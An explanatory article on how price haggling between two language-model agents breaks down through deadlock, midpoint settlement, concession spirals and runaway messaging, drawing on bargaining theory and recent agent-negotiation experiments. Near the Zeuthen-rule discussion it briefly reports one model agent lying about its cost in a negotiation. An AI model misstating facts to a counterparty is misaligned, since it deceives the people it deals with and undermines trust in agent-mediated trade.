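# How bargaining between two language-model agents breaks down

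## How two agents haggle, and four ways it fails

Automated bargaining is the use of software to settle a price between a buyer and a seller. Computer scientists have built bargaining programs for decades, and the early ones mostly exchanged bare numbers. More recently, researchers have used large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and people have already let these models trade real goods for them. A model doing this work is called an agent. It acts for a person or firm by repeatedly sending messages and calling tools (small programs that, for example, register an offer), without anyone approving each step. When both sides use an agent, no human takes part. The bargaining can then break down in ways that are rare between people. Four of these are deadlock, instant agreement at the halfway point, runaway concessions and endless messages.

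### One haggle, step by step

Suppose a seller lists a second-hand office chair at $100 but will not accept less than $60, and a buyer will not pay more than $90. These limits are called reservation prices. Each party puts its own reservation price into its agent's instructions, where the other agent cannot see it.

The agents' instructions are written in ordinary prose. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) prints its prompts in full. The seller's agent got the retail price, the wholesale cost, an order to get the highest price possible and a ban on selling below cost. The buyer's agent got the retail price, a budget, an order to pay as little as possible and a rule to reject anything over budget. Both were told to keep their messages short and not to reveal their strategy. Neither prompt includes a rule for when to give up if the agents are making no progress.

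A controlling program then runs the turns. It sends the buyer's instructions to a model and adds the opening message it gets back to a transcript. It sends the transcript and the seller's instructions to the seller's model, adds the reply, and goes back to the buyer. In the basic version of this loop, a model keeps no memory between turns beyond what is in the text, so it rereads the whole transcript before each reply. If every message is 100 words long, the models write 3,000 words over thirty messages and read 43,500 words of transcript. Doubling the number of messages roughly quadruples the reading.

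The loop stops when one side accepts, when one side refuses outright, or when the program reaches a limit on turns. Acceptance can be hard to recognise in prose, where a price may be an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Zhu and colleagues had a separate model, GPT-4o, read the latest messages after each round and classify the buyer's as acceptance, rejection or a wish to continue, with a cap of 30 rounds. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity by making every offer, acceptance and refusal a tool call, separate from the chat. Their agents had ten rounds and at most three tool calls a turn. The protocol is the set of rules, enforced by software, that determine who may send what and when, and which messages are binding.

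In the chair example, any price from $60 to $90 suits both sides. This interval is the bargaining range (the literature's "zone of possible agreement"), and its $30 width is the surplus that a deal divides between them. At $70, the seller gains $10 and the buyer $20. A concession is a change in one's own offer towards the other side's. Bergemann and colleagues measure it as a share of the distance between a side's previous offer and its limit. A seller with limit *s* who drops from *p*₁ to *p*₂ has conceded (*p*₁ − *p*₂)/(*p*₁ − *s*), so the chair seller concedes 10/40, or a quarter, by going from $100 to $90. A rate above 1 would put the seller's offer below the seller's own limit. Accepting a price worse than one's own limit is a limit violation.

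Neither agent can see the range, or even whether there is one. If the buyer's limit had been $50, the range would have been empty and the right result would have been no deal. The usual headline figure, the deal rate, is the share of haggles that end in agreement, so it doesn't separate correct refusals from failures to reach a possible deal. Zhu and colleagues count a haggle that hits the cap as a rejection, so a prompt walk-away and thirty rounds without agreement count the same in their deal rate. They had to count deadlocks separately to tell the two apart.

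### What people bring to a haggle

People rarely get near a turn limit when they haggle. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) covers 25 million haggles on eBay, where each side could make three offers and an offer lapsed after 48 hours. The average haggle had 1.66 offers. About 45% ended in a deal, and only about 1.1% reached the turn limit. When a seller declined the first offer, 63% of buyers never made another.

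Haggles elsewhere take more offers, though not many more. In *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021) compared seven real settings, including rickshaw rides in Jaipur (55 seconds per haggle), American wholesale used cars (several hours between offers) and injury claims that can take months. The averages ranged from 3 to 5.5 offers, even though they excluded haggles that ended before a third offer.

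People stop haggling mostly because continuing has a cost. Backus and Tadelis (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, report that eBay buyers are more inclined to pay the asking price when an item is listed under $50, and that sellers of cheap goods tend to accept an offer instead of countering it. Both patterns are what one would expect if each round of haggling had a fixed cost. Zhang, Manchanda and Chu (2016), in *Meet Me Halfway*, put the cost for people buying phones on the Chinese marketplace Taobao at about 9 yuan ($1.50), a little under the lowest minimum hourly wage in China. Their figure covers time, effort and embarrassment, and the later journal version of *Meet Me Halfway* models loss of face as a separate cost.

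*Beyond Propensity* (Hunsaker, Zhang and Lee, 2025) reports five studies with 5,881 Americans. In one of them, 49.7% of adults said they would pay to avoid negotiating. The science magazine Nautilus attributed this more to fear of conflict or stigma than to laziness or bad arithmetic.

These costs are a nuisance to the people who bear them, but they also end haggles. Backus and colleagues, writing about people on eBay, remark in passing that without some cost of bargaining, players could carry on even with no surplus left to divide. That is also a fair description of two agents in a loop.

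An agent does not tire, because it computes its thirtieth reply the same way as its first, only with more text to read. The owner pays for that computation, and the cost affects the agent's offers only if someone has written it into the instructions. A model can sound embarrassed, but it loses no standing with anyone by repeating the same offer six times. It also doesn't take a break to ask a spouse or a manager, during which a human buyer may cool off or get a new limit. On eBay, a buyer can leave by doing nothing, since the offer lapses. In the turn loop every message triggers another, so an agent has to act to leave, such as by calling the "quit" tool that Bergemann and colleagues provide.

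Time is the only item on this list that researchers have isolated by experiment. Human bargainers concede more as a deadline approaches, and their deals cluster just before it. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. The agents saw the full dialogue at every turn but had no clock, and the program subtracted from the time limit however long each message would take a person to say. Pairs of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (the chat version) closed 4% of deals when told the limit only at the start, and 32% when shown the seconds remaining at every turn. They closed 98% to 100% when the limit was set in turns (five to nine) instead of minutes.

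So the agents could negotiate, and they could work to a limit they could count. They did badly when nothing in the transcript showed the limit getting closer. A reminder at each turn to act with urgency, without any numbers, worked better than the countdown. The countdown's effect varied a good deal between models. GPT-4.1 closed 45% of deals without it and 72% with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost none either way. When Sehgal and colleagues removed the speech delay and allowed two minutes or more, nearly every GPT-5.1 pair reached a deal, so the finding applies to tight time limits. The study had no human comparison group, and it tested models from 2025; later models may track time better.

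### What makes an outcome degenerate

An outcome is degenerate if it no longer depends on what the parties want or can afford, or if reaching it costs more than it can yield. A bad price alone does not make an outcome degenerate. Some agents bargain poorly, as some people do, and a buyer who pays $88 for the chair has lost most of the surplus without the bargaining having broken down.

Checking whether the price depends on the limits takes more than one haggle. Suppose the chair sells for $75, the exact middle of the range. That price could come from good bargaining on both sides or from a reflex that would have produced $75 whatever the limits were. To find out which, we have to change the limits and run the haggle again. Zhu and colleagues do this with five budgets per product, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

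The cost condition is simpler. The surplus on the chair is $30, so if the two sides together spend more than that on haggling, they would have been better off not haggling. When the range is empty, there is nothing to gain, and every message sent after an agent could have worked that out is wasted.

### The four failures

Zhu and colleagues define deadlock as a haggle that reaches its turn limit with neither a deal nor an explicit refusal. In the typical case they describe, a buyer's agent keeps asking for a lower price after the seller has named a firm bottom line. In an invented example, the seller's agent writes, "$85 is my final price." The buyer's agent answers, "I appreciate that. Could you do $80?" The seller's agent replies, "I understand, but $85 really is the best I can offer," and twenty more rounds go the same way. Both agents' limits allow a deal at $85, so they lose $30 of surplus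 by failing to agree. A repetition loop is a series of turns that restate the same position or offer in new words. Deadlock and repetition loops often occur together, but agents that move towards each other by ten cents a turn can deadlock without repeating an offer. Holding firm on a price is a good tactic until the other side has plainly stopped moving.

In midpoint settlement, the agents quickly agree on a price halfway between two already proposed, whatever each side's real limits are. In another invented example, the chair is listed at $100 and the buyer's agent offers $40. The seller's agent writes, "Shall we meet in the middle at $70?" and the buyer's agent accepts.

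People also split the difference, and this failure is the hardest of the four to tell apart from normal behaviour. Keniston and colleagues found that offers clustered exactly halfway between the last two in all seven of their settings, and that people were more likely to accept a halfway offer than one slightly better for them. They also explain why a halfway offer can seem fair. If the buyer turns down $100, the seller can no longer assume the buyer's limit is above $100, and if the seller turns down $40, the buyer can no longer assume the seller's limit is below $40. The bargaining range can then be no wider than the gap between the two offers, and $70 cuts that gap in half.

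But the real range is $60 to $90, and its midpoint is $75, not $70. The midpoint of the two offers also moves with the opening numbers. If the seller had listed the chair at $160, splitting the difference would have given $100, which is more than the buyer can pay. People have some protection against this. Keniston and colleagues found that sellers were less willing to split the difference after an extremely low offer. An agent that always splits it lets the other side move the price by opening with a more extreme number.

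A concession spiral is a run of concessions, by one side or both, that the other's offers do not justify. In an invented case, the seller's agent has an owner who will take no less than $60. It asks $85, and the buyer's agent offers $50. The seller's agent drops to $70, the buyer's agent repeats its $50 offer, and the seller's agent drops again to $55. The first drop gives up $15 of the $25 between the asking price and the limit, a rate of 0.6. The second gives up $15 when only $10 is left, a rate of 1.5, which puts the price below the owner's limit. If the buyer's agent accepts, the spiral ends in a limit violation. On eBay, by contrast, Backus and Tadelis found that large concessions tend to be met with large ones, so a bargainer who gets nothing back has a reason to stop conceding.

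In runaway message volume, the agents keep sending messages, or use more computation on each one, after this has stopped changing the outcome. The price they agree on may still be perfectly good. In an invented example, the agents have settled on $75 for a chair and then continue: "Thank you, it was a pleasure doing business with you!" "The pleasure was all mine. Enjoy the chair!" "I certainly will, and thank you again for your flexibility!" After each line, the program has to request another. A model can also generate too much text within a single turn, where a reader of the transcript would never see it. Sehgal and colleagues found that one small model, Qwen3-8B, produced about 2,500 tokens (word fragments) of private reasoning per message with its reasoning mode switched on. It ran out of time after very few turns and closed hardly any deals.

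Several of these exchanges have the same accommodating tone. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the poor bargaining of general-purpose models to training that rewards fluency and agreeableness, but they offer this as a motivation for their work and do not test it. The obvious cause to consider is post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers make it helpful and agreeable, often using human ratings. One way to look for a shared cause is to compare self-play, where a model bargains with a copy of itself, with cross-play, where it bargains with a different model. The comparison is imperfect because two models from different companies may well have been trained to be agreeable in much the same way.

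## What bargaining theory predicts when waiting costs nothing

Economists' results on how two parties divide a surplus show what competent bargainers would do, though they don't predict what language models will do. This comparison helps to separate real mistakes from sensible outcomes that only look odd. The best-known result assumes that bargainers lose something by waiting, which may not be true of two agents in a loop.

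### Why an even split

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, left out the haggling altogether. He imagined two people who are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences, and asked which deal they should expect to reach. He measured each person's gain against having no deal, and set three conditions:

- No other available deal is better for both people.
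- If they would pick a certain deal from a long list, they still pick it when someone strikes other deals off the list.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, both gain equally.

Nash proved that the only deal that meets these conditions is the one that maximizes the product of the two gains. For the chair, with limits of $60 and $90, the product at a price *p* is (*p* − 60)(90 − *p*). It is 200 at both $70 and $80, and its maximum is 225 at $75, where each side gains $15.

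With money, the two sides split the gains equally, because any price in the range gives them $30 in total and the situation is symmetric. Without money, the measured gains can be unequal. In Nash's own barter example, Bill and Jack swap small possessions such as a book and a pen, and the best trade gains Bill 12 units of satisfaction and Jack 5. The two scales are arbitrary, so this doesn't mean that Bill does better.

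Working out the $75 takes knowledge of both limits, so Nash's argument gives no support to the midpoint of two opening offers.

### How impatience settles a haggle

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled the haggling itself. In his model, two players take turns proposing how to divide a fixed sum, with no limit on the number of rounds, and each round of delay makes a deal worth less. A discount factor δ measures each player's patience. With δ = 0.9, a dollar received one round from now is worth 90 cents today. Both players know the sum and both discount factors.

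Suppose player 1 asks for a share *x* whenever it is player 1's turn, and player 2 asks for *y*. Player 2 can accept what player 1 leaves, 1 − *x*, or wait a round and get *y*, which is worth δ₂*y* now. Player 1 has no reason to leave more than that, so 1 − *x* = δ₂*y*. By the same reasoning, 1 − *y* = δ₁*x*. Solving the two equations gives the first proposer's share:

*x* = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

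When both discount factors are 0.9, the first mover's share of the surplus is 0.526. A chair seller who went first would ask for $75.79, and the buyer would accept at once. At 0.99 the share is 0.503, and it tends to one half as both factors approach 1, so two very patient players end up near Nash's even split. A difference in patience matters far more than who goes first. If the seller's factor is 0.9 and the buyer's is 0.4, a seller who goes first gets 94% of the surplus. People show a milder form of this on eBay. Bergemann and colleagues note that more patient buyers there get lower prices.

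Language models respond to stated patience too, though less than theory predicts. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main experiments, they told each agent both discount factors. They compared the results with a model related to Rubinstein's in which only the buyer knows how strong demand is. With a patient seller (0.9) and an impatient buyer (0.4), the predicted buyer's share of the surplus was about 13%, but the buyer got about 40%. With the discount factors swapped, the prediction was 91% and the buyer got 71%. All nine language models split the surplus more evenly than predicted.

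In Rubinstein's model, the players always agree on the first offer, because the proposer works out what waiting would be worth to the other player and offers exactly that. The whole prediction, including the speed of the deal, therefore depends on how much the players lose by waiting.

### When delay is free

If both discount factors are exactly 1, the formula becomes 0/0. The two equations turn into one, *x* + *y* = 1, and every division satisfies it. Either the seller or the buyer can hold out for 90% of the surplus, because getting it a round later is worth just as much.

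Endless disagreement also becomes consistent with rational play. Suppose the chair's buyer and seller each demand the whole $30, and each treats any softer offer as a sign that the other is about to give in completely. If the seller offers the buyer $10, the buyer refuses and holds out for all $30, since the buyer loses nothing by waiting. The seller therefore gains nothing by softening, and neither does the buyer, so both can demand everything forever. This standoff would stop being rational if each round of delay reduced a deal's value by just 1%, because a buyer would rather take $29.90 now than $30 a round later.

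*Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) shows that even when waiting is costly, Rubinstein's game can have several rational outcomes if the players' payoffs during a disagreement depend on how they act during it.

A turn limit restores a prediction, but a one-sided one. Suppose delay is free, both sides know each other's price limits, and the seller makes the last offer. The buyer must then accept that offer or get nothing, and the seller loses nothing by waiting to make it. The seller therefore gets nearly all of the $30, whichever round the deal comes in. Two rational players who know each other's price limits would never reach a 30-round cap without a deal, though they would care a great deal about who makes the last offer.

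Liang and Xu point out that a round of bargaining between two models takes seconds, so the discount factor written into an agent's prompt need not match what its owner actually loses from delay. The owner can choose that number freely. Liang and Xu also write that commercial purchasing systems such as Pactum and Arkestro don't give their agents a discount factor at all.

When Liang and Xu removed discounting from the prompts and the payoffs, the average negotiation grew from 3.39 rounds to 4.02, and the agents captured about the same share of the possible surplus. So the negotiations did not go on endlessly, even though theory gives no unique prediction without discounting. The setting was favourable, however, because the agents had at most ten rounds, made formal offers alongside their messages, and knew every number in the game except the buyer's demand.

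Theory can also predict a definite split without assuming impatience. The economist Rasmusen derives an exact 50–50 split from the risk that tough bargaining makes talks collapse. Whoever is getting the bigger share loses more from a collapse, and so has less reason to be tough. For agents that exchange offers every few seconds, such a risk is easier to imagine than a real preference for having the money a moment sooner.

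### Why some good deals must fail

Unlike Rubinstein's players, two agents with hidden limits do not know how much there is to divide. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, assumed that each side knows its own limit and treats the other's as a random draw from a known range. They proved that if the two ranges overlap and every value within them is possible, no bargaining rules can produce a deal exactly when one is worthwhile, unless the rules make someone take part at an expected loss or rely on an outsider's subsidy.

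Each side gains by misstating its limit. A seller who would take $60 can often get a better price by acting as if the limit were $70. The seller accepts that this will sometimes lose a deal that would have suited both sides.

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's worked example, the buyer's and seller's limits are each equally likely to fall anywhere in the same interval. If that interval is $0 to $100, the best possible rules produce a trade only when the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's. About 44% of worthwhile deals fail, but these are the ones with the least to gain, so only about 16% of the surplus is lost.

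A simple game achieves this best result. Each side secretly writes down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, a seller with limit *s* asks for ⅔*s* + 25, and a buyer with limit *b* bids ⅔*b* + 8.33. The chair's seller asks for $65, the buyer bids $68.33, and they trade at $66.67. If the buyer's limit were $80, the bid would be $61.67 and there would be no sale, even though a deal would have created $20 of surplus.

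When limits are hidden, a deal rate below 100% therefore doesn't prove that the agents bargained badly, even if a deal was possible every time. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, by Garratt and Pycia (2014), shows that fully efficient trade can be possible if willingness to pay rises with wealth. But an agent with a fixed dollar limit in its prompt fits Myerson and Satterthwaite's original assumption well.

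Hidden limits don't explain every lost deal. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports a negotiation between two language-model agents in which the seller's cost was 22.4, the buyer's value was 26.6, and each agent knew only its own number. The deal failed because the seller rejected a final price of 26, which would have given it 3.6 of the 4.2 available. Hidden limits can explain why a seller holds out while further offers may still come, but after the last offer the seller's only alternative to 3.6 was nothing.

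### Two simple rules that go wrong

Suppose the seller of the chair opens at $100 and the buyer at $60. They then take turns, starting with the seller, and each moves halfway to the other's last offer.

| Round | Seller asks | Buyer offers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| 1 | $80 | $70 | $10 |
| 2 | $75 | $72.50 | $2.50 |
| 3 | $73.75 | $73.125 | $0.625 |

Each move halves the gap between the offers, so a round of two moves cuts it to a quarter. The seller, who moves first, gives up $20, then $5, then $1.25, and so on, for a total of 20/(1 − ¼) = $26.67. The price therefore tends to $73.33, below the $80 midpoint of the opening offers. The side that moves first concedes two thirds of the original gap. If the buyer had moved first, the price would have tended to $86.67.

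So two agents that follow the same even-handed rule get an uneven result, and the order of moves alone changes the price by $13.33. Smaller steps reduce the first mover's disadvantage. If each side closed a tenth of the remaining gap at a time, the first mover would concede about 53% of the original gap.

The two sides also never agree, because the gap falls below one cent after six rounds but never reaches zero. They still wouldn't agree if each accepted any offer at least as good as what it would ask for next, because the seller's next price is always a little above the buyer's last offer. The agents need an explicit tolerance. If they accept any offer within a dollar of their own, the seller takes $73.125 after the third round.

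The rule doesn't depend on the limits. If the seller's limit were $78, any price from $78 to $90 would suit both sides, but the seller's second concession, to $75, would already be below that limit.

Two agents that each concede only after the other has conceded will deadlock, even though either would do well against an agent that keeps halving the gap. The seller asks $100, the buyer offers $60, and both repeat themselves until the program stops them. Following the rule more patiently or intelligently would not help, because the rule never lets either agent concede first. If the seller dropped to $99 and each side then matched the other's last concession, they would meet at $80 after twenty concessions each.

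### How older bargaining programs avoided this

Before language models, computer scientists who built bargaining programs had to settle these matters explicitly. Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nick Jennings offered one answer in 1998 with their "negotiation decision functions". *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) describes these as concession strategies with adjustable parameters, which use a deadline and the other side's behaviour to set the next offer.

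In a common version based on time alone, a seller who opens at $100, has a limit of $60 and must finish by round 10 asks for

100 − 40(*t*/10)^*k*

dollars in round *t*. With *k* = 1 the seller drops $4 every round. With *k* = 5 the seller is still asking $98.75 at half time and makes nearly all the concessions at the end. With *k* = 0.2 the price is down to about $65 by half time.

Whatever *k* is, the offer reaches the limit at the deadline and never passes it, so the program can't agree to a loss. It also keeps conceding if the other side doesn't. If the buyer uses the same kind of rule, climbing by $3 a round from $60 to a limit of $90, the two offers cross in round 6 at about $77. When there is a range of prices acceptable to both sides and they share a deadline, their offers must cross by the end. The deadline plays the same role here as impatience in Rubinstein's model. But a buyer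 who recognises the pattern can wait until round 10 and pay $60. Versions that also react to the other side's concessions reduce this risk, but they bring back the question of who moves first.

Another answer is to set rules that keep the agents from stalling indefinitely. In the monotonic concession protocol, which Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin developed in the 1990s, both agents make proposals simultaneously in each round. They reach a deal if either agent offers the other at least as much as the other asked for. Otherwise, each agent may repeat its proposal or concede, but may not take back a concession. If both repeat their proposals in the same round, the talks end without a deal.

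The two agents that wait for each other would therefore stop after one repetition instead of thirty. If each concession must be at least one dollar, a $40 gap can last for at most 40 concessions. Without this minimum, the halving agents would go on forever, because they never retreat either. Some current systems for language-model agents similarly enforce one-way offers.

The protocol still leaves open who should concede. Rosenschein and Zlotkin took their answer from the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen, who had proposed it in 1930. Each agent compares what it would lose by accepting the other's proposal with what it would lose if the talks failed:

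risk = (gain from own proposal − gain from the other's proposal) / gain from own proposal

The agent with the lower figure has more to lose if bargaining fails, so it concedes just enough to make the other agent's figure the lower one.

Suppose the chair's seller asks $85 and the buyer offers $70. The seller would gain $25 at its own price and $10 at the buyer's, so its risk is 15/25, or 0.6. The buyer would gain $20 at its own price and $5 at the seller's, so its risk is 15/20, or 0.75. The seller's risk is lower, so it must concede, and it has to go just below $80 before the buyer must concede in turn. In whole dollars, the seller drops to $79, the buyer rises to $72, the seller drops to $77, the buyer rises to $74, and the seller drops to $75, which the buyer accepts. This is Nash's price, because two agents that follow Zeuthen's rule always reach the deal with the largest product of gains.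 When the gains are in money, the side asking for the larger profit must concede, much as in Rasmusen's account of why the greedier side softens.

This only works if each agent knows the other's gains, and therefore its limit. If the limits are hidden, an agent must guess them or believe what the other side says, and a seller that claims a limit of $70 appears to have less to lose. Language-model agents do make such claims. *Who Should Know What?* includes a price negotiation between different models in which one lied about its cost.

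### The same fairness rule and no trade

Giving both agents the same idea of fairness might seem a way round all this. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, shows why it may not be. In Xie's mathematical model, the seller's agent promises to leave the buyer a share η of what the item is worth to the buyer. The buyer's agent insists on a share σ of that worth. Neither agent knows the true figure, and each works from its own estimate, *m*ₛ for the seller's agent and *m*ᵦ for the buyer's. The seller's agent asks for (1 − η)*m*ₛ, the buyer's agent pays at most (1 − σ)*m*ᵦ, and they trade only if

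*m*ₛ/*m*ᵦ ≤ (1 − σ)/(1 − η)

If both shares are 20%, the right-hand side is 1, and any offer fails if the seller's agent has the higher estimate. Suppose the seller's agent thinks the chair is worth $100 to the buyer, and the buyer's agent thinks $90. The seller's agent asks $80 and the buyer's agent can pay at most $72, so there is no sale, even though the seller would have been happy with $60. If each agent is equally likely to have the higher estimate, half of all offers fail, however small the disagreement. If the seller's agent left the buyer 25% and the buyer's agent still insisted on 20%, they could trade whenever the seller's agent's estimate was no more than about 7% above the buyer's agent's.

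Proof that the seller's agent followed its rule would not save the chair sale, because the agents disagree about what the chair is worth. The sale might go through if evidence for the seller's estimate persuaded the buyer's agent to raise its own. Xie also finds that owners who can't check on the other side may give their own agents stricter rules, which makes such refusals more likely. In Xie's setup, one agent names a price and the other accepts it, refuses it or buys more evidence before deciding, so they don't haggle. If they bargained in a loop with no rule for leaving, the same instructions would produce a deadlock, which better arguments could end only if they changed an agent's estimate.

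### Which of the four failures could be rational

Of the ways bargaining can break down, deadlock is the easiest to defend as rational. When each side's limit is hidden from the other, even good bargainers must miss some deals that would benefit both. If each side also loses nothing by waiting, a stand-off can last forever without either making a mistake. This defence is weaker for the deadlocks seen in practice. An agent that has learned everything it can from the other's refusals gains nothing by sending the same offer for the twentieth time, and if sending messages has any downside, it should leave. On the last turn, it should accept any price better than its limit.

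Settling at the midpoint can be rational, depending on how the two prices were chosen. The sealed-price game always splits the difference, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other rules do better in their example. Splitting the difference works there because both sides choose their prices with their limits in mind, so the midpoint moves when the limits do. Researchers have also measured language-model agents accepting the midpoint of whatever two offers have been made, and that midpoint need not reflect the agents' limits.

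Repeated concessions can make sense up to a point, even if the other side makes none. A seller in a hurry may have good reason to drop its price twice in a row, and a buyer who refuses $85 and then $80 has given the seller some evidence that the buyer's limit is low. If the seller loses nothing by waiting, only the second reason applies. In all of these theories, a seller should never go below its own limit, because it is always better off refusing. Bergemann and colleagues' formal model treats a limit violation as infinitely bad. One-way rules don't prevent these violations and can make matters worse, because they forbid an agent that has mistakenly offered to sell at $55 from withdrawing the offer.

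Runaway message volume is the hardest to defend, because owners pay for the extra messages. Another round can't be worth more than the amount still in dispute, which is zero once the agents have agreed on a price. In the halving example, the two sides are only 62.5 cents apart after three rounds, so a fourth round that costs a dollar can't pay for itself when either side could simply accept.

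## Free-text price haggles: deadlock, early settlement and overpayment

Theory shows which outcomes a competent bargainer could defend. To see which outcomes language models produce, researchers give two of them a product and a pair of price limits and let them haggle in ordinary prose. In the main experiment of this kind, Zhu and colleagues had nine models play both buyer and seller: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and two small Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. All nine now have successors.

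Zhu and colleagues sampled 50 products from a catalogue of 100 real products. The catalogue includes a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and a wholesale cost of $21,596. The retail prices are real, but a language model estimated the wholesale costs from the specifications and typical profit margins. The buyer's five budgets for the Camry ranged from $32,394 down to $17,277. The lowest budget is below the wholesale cost, so any sale would put the buyer over budget, the seller below cost, or both. At $20,000, for example, the buyer would be $2,723 over budget and the seller $1,596 below cost.

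### Deadlock

Zhu and colleagues counted deadlocks by hand from the transcripts. Deadlocks were most common when a weak model was buying on a low budget, and Qwen2.5-7B was the worst. Zhu and colleagues suspect that weak models keep pressing a seller who has named a final price because they can't tell when more haggling is futile.

At the lowest budget, though, there was no deal to be made. The agents should have stopped sooner, but they wasted only the cost of the messages. That is much less than the $30 of surplus the two owners lost to deadlock in the chair example.

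The experiment's design also made deadlock more likely. Neither agent's prompt mentions the 30-round cap or penalizes extra rounds, and the buyer's prompt asks for the lowest possible price. A buyer's agent that asks for a discount for the twentieth time is following its instructions. Sehgal and colleagues' agents closed nearly every deal when they had a turn limit, so adding a line about the cap to the prompts might have prevented many of these deadlocks. Also, only the buyer's agent could end a haggle, because the judging model classified only the buyer's intent. If the seller's agent had written, "I'm sorry, we're done here," the program would have asked the buyer's agent for another message.

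Newer models have much less trouble reaching a deal. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticPay, a set of negotiation tasks over goods such as used phones, holiday rentals and whole businesses. The first version, from February 2026, had 111 tasks, many with several buyers, sellers or products, and a limit of 20 rounds. In the main test, each model bargained with copies of itself. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash reached a deal every time, and the first two needed fewer than four rounds on average. Two small models often ran out of rounds, Qwen3-14B in 20.7% of tasks and Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 15 rounds, in 48.6%. Each model attempted each task only once, so these rates come from 23 and 54 failures.

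AgenticPay's agents couldn't walk away either. Their prompts require a price offer every turn and include a phrase for accepting but none for refusing, so every failure was a timeout.

Many of the failed negotiations came very close to a deal. In 10 of Qwen3-14B's 23 failures and 25 of Llama's 54, the two prices came within $5 of each other. Agents that keep halving the gap between their offers also get close without agreeing. In one transcript, two Qwen3-14B agents start at $8,000 and $9,600 for a software subscription and reach $8,700 and $8,750 by the third round. The seller's agent then lowers its price to $8,702.50, $8,701 and finally, in the eighth round, $8,700. The buyer's agent objects that even $8,701 is "slightly over our budget", though it had earlier talked of finalizing within $9,000.

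A Llama transcript about a used Rolex shows a stranger failure, in which the two agents nearly agree and then both raise their prices until the haggle times out. The buyer's agent opens at $9,200 and the seller's at $9,500, and a round later they are at $9,300 and $9,400. By the end, the seller's agent is asking $10,450 and the buyer's agent is offering $10,150, which is $750 more than a price it could have accepted in round two. The seller's agent keeps describing its increases as meeting the buyer halfway, and both agents repeat almost the same paragraph each turn. This is a deadlock and a repetition loop, but the buyer's agent is also making concessions to a seller that keeps raising its price.

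Liu and colleagues also had different models bargain with each other, and most of the failures to reach a deal disappeared. In tasks with one buyer, one seller and one product, Llama-3.1-8B reached a deal 46% of the time with a copy of itself and 87.5% of the time with other models. Qwen3-14B also reached a deal 87.5% of the time with other models. The three stronger models always reached a deal in these mixed pairings, so every failure must have been between two weaker models. One capable agent seems to be enough to secure a deal, though the 87.5% figures could each come from as few as eight negotiations.

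### Reading prices out of prose

Zhu and colleagues' numbers depend on how well other models read the transcripts. One prompt had a model extract a single price from each of the seller's messages, leaving out warranties, gifts and accessories. If the seller's agent holds its price but adds a $3,000 warranty, it has made a concession that the recorded prices don't show. If the buyer's agent offers $24,000 and the seller's agent replies "Deal!", the reply contains no price to extract, so the program might record the seller's previous, higher price. That could look like an overspend.

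Refusals are also hard to classify. Under its prompt, the buyer's agent must reject any price over budget and explain that it can't afford it. It might write, "I'm afraid that's more than I can afford. Would you take $17,000?" The judge's prompt lists being unable to afford the price as a sign of rejection and a counteroffer as a sign that the haggle continues, and this message contains both. A judge that always chose "continue" would turn some refusals into deadlocks.

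Liu and colleagues dealt with part of this by making each agent put its price in a fixed tag. Their prompt also warns agents to state the total, not the price per unit, and gives the example of 10,000 units at 40 cents each. This makes the number easy to read, but the agent's intent can still be unclear. In the software haggle, the buyer's agent kept adding the acceptance phrase to offers below the seller's price. A later version of AgenticPay requires both sides to submit identical contracts before there is a deal.

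*TERMS-Bench* (2026) goes further and has the buyer's agent reply only with structured data, where "accept" always means the other side's current offer. Such formats remove the ambiguity, but they don't necessarily change how the agents bargain. Liang and Xu let their agents chat alongside formal offers, and found that the patterns in their results held when they allowed only the offers. Bergemann and colleagues' deal rates don't depend on a judge's reading either.

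### Early settlement

Buyers' agents with larger budgets haggled less. Zhu and colleagues found that the discount from the retail price fell as the budget rose, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the budgets with the largest and smallest discounts, or about $2,400 on the Camry. When the budget was at or above retail, the agents tended to accept the seller's price as soon as they could afford it. A larger budget was no reason to pay more, since the prompt asked for the lowest price at every budget.

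Part of the gap may arise because a buyer who sticks to a budget of $21,596 can only get the Camry at 20% off or more, while a buyer with $32,394 can pay full price. The better evidence that buyers misused the budget is that those who could afford full price stopped haggling when they reached an affordable offer. They accepted offers because they were within budget, when the budget should only have limited what they paid.

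The agents here agree quickly, but on whatever price the seller's agent asked rather than a midpoint. In AgenticPay, Liu and colleagues print one sample haggle each from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus, and all three do end exactly halfway between the last two competing offers. A jacket sells for $133 after offers of $132 and $134, a phone for $500 after $490 and $510, and five nights in a beach apartment for $750 after $740 and $760.

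Three samples are too few to show how common this accommodating behaviour is, and the prompts encourage it. Both prompts tell the agent to close only when the price seems "reasonably balanced", and the seller's prompt describes someone friendly who wants a deal that benefits both sides. We therefore can't attribute the behaviour to the agents' training alone.

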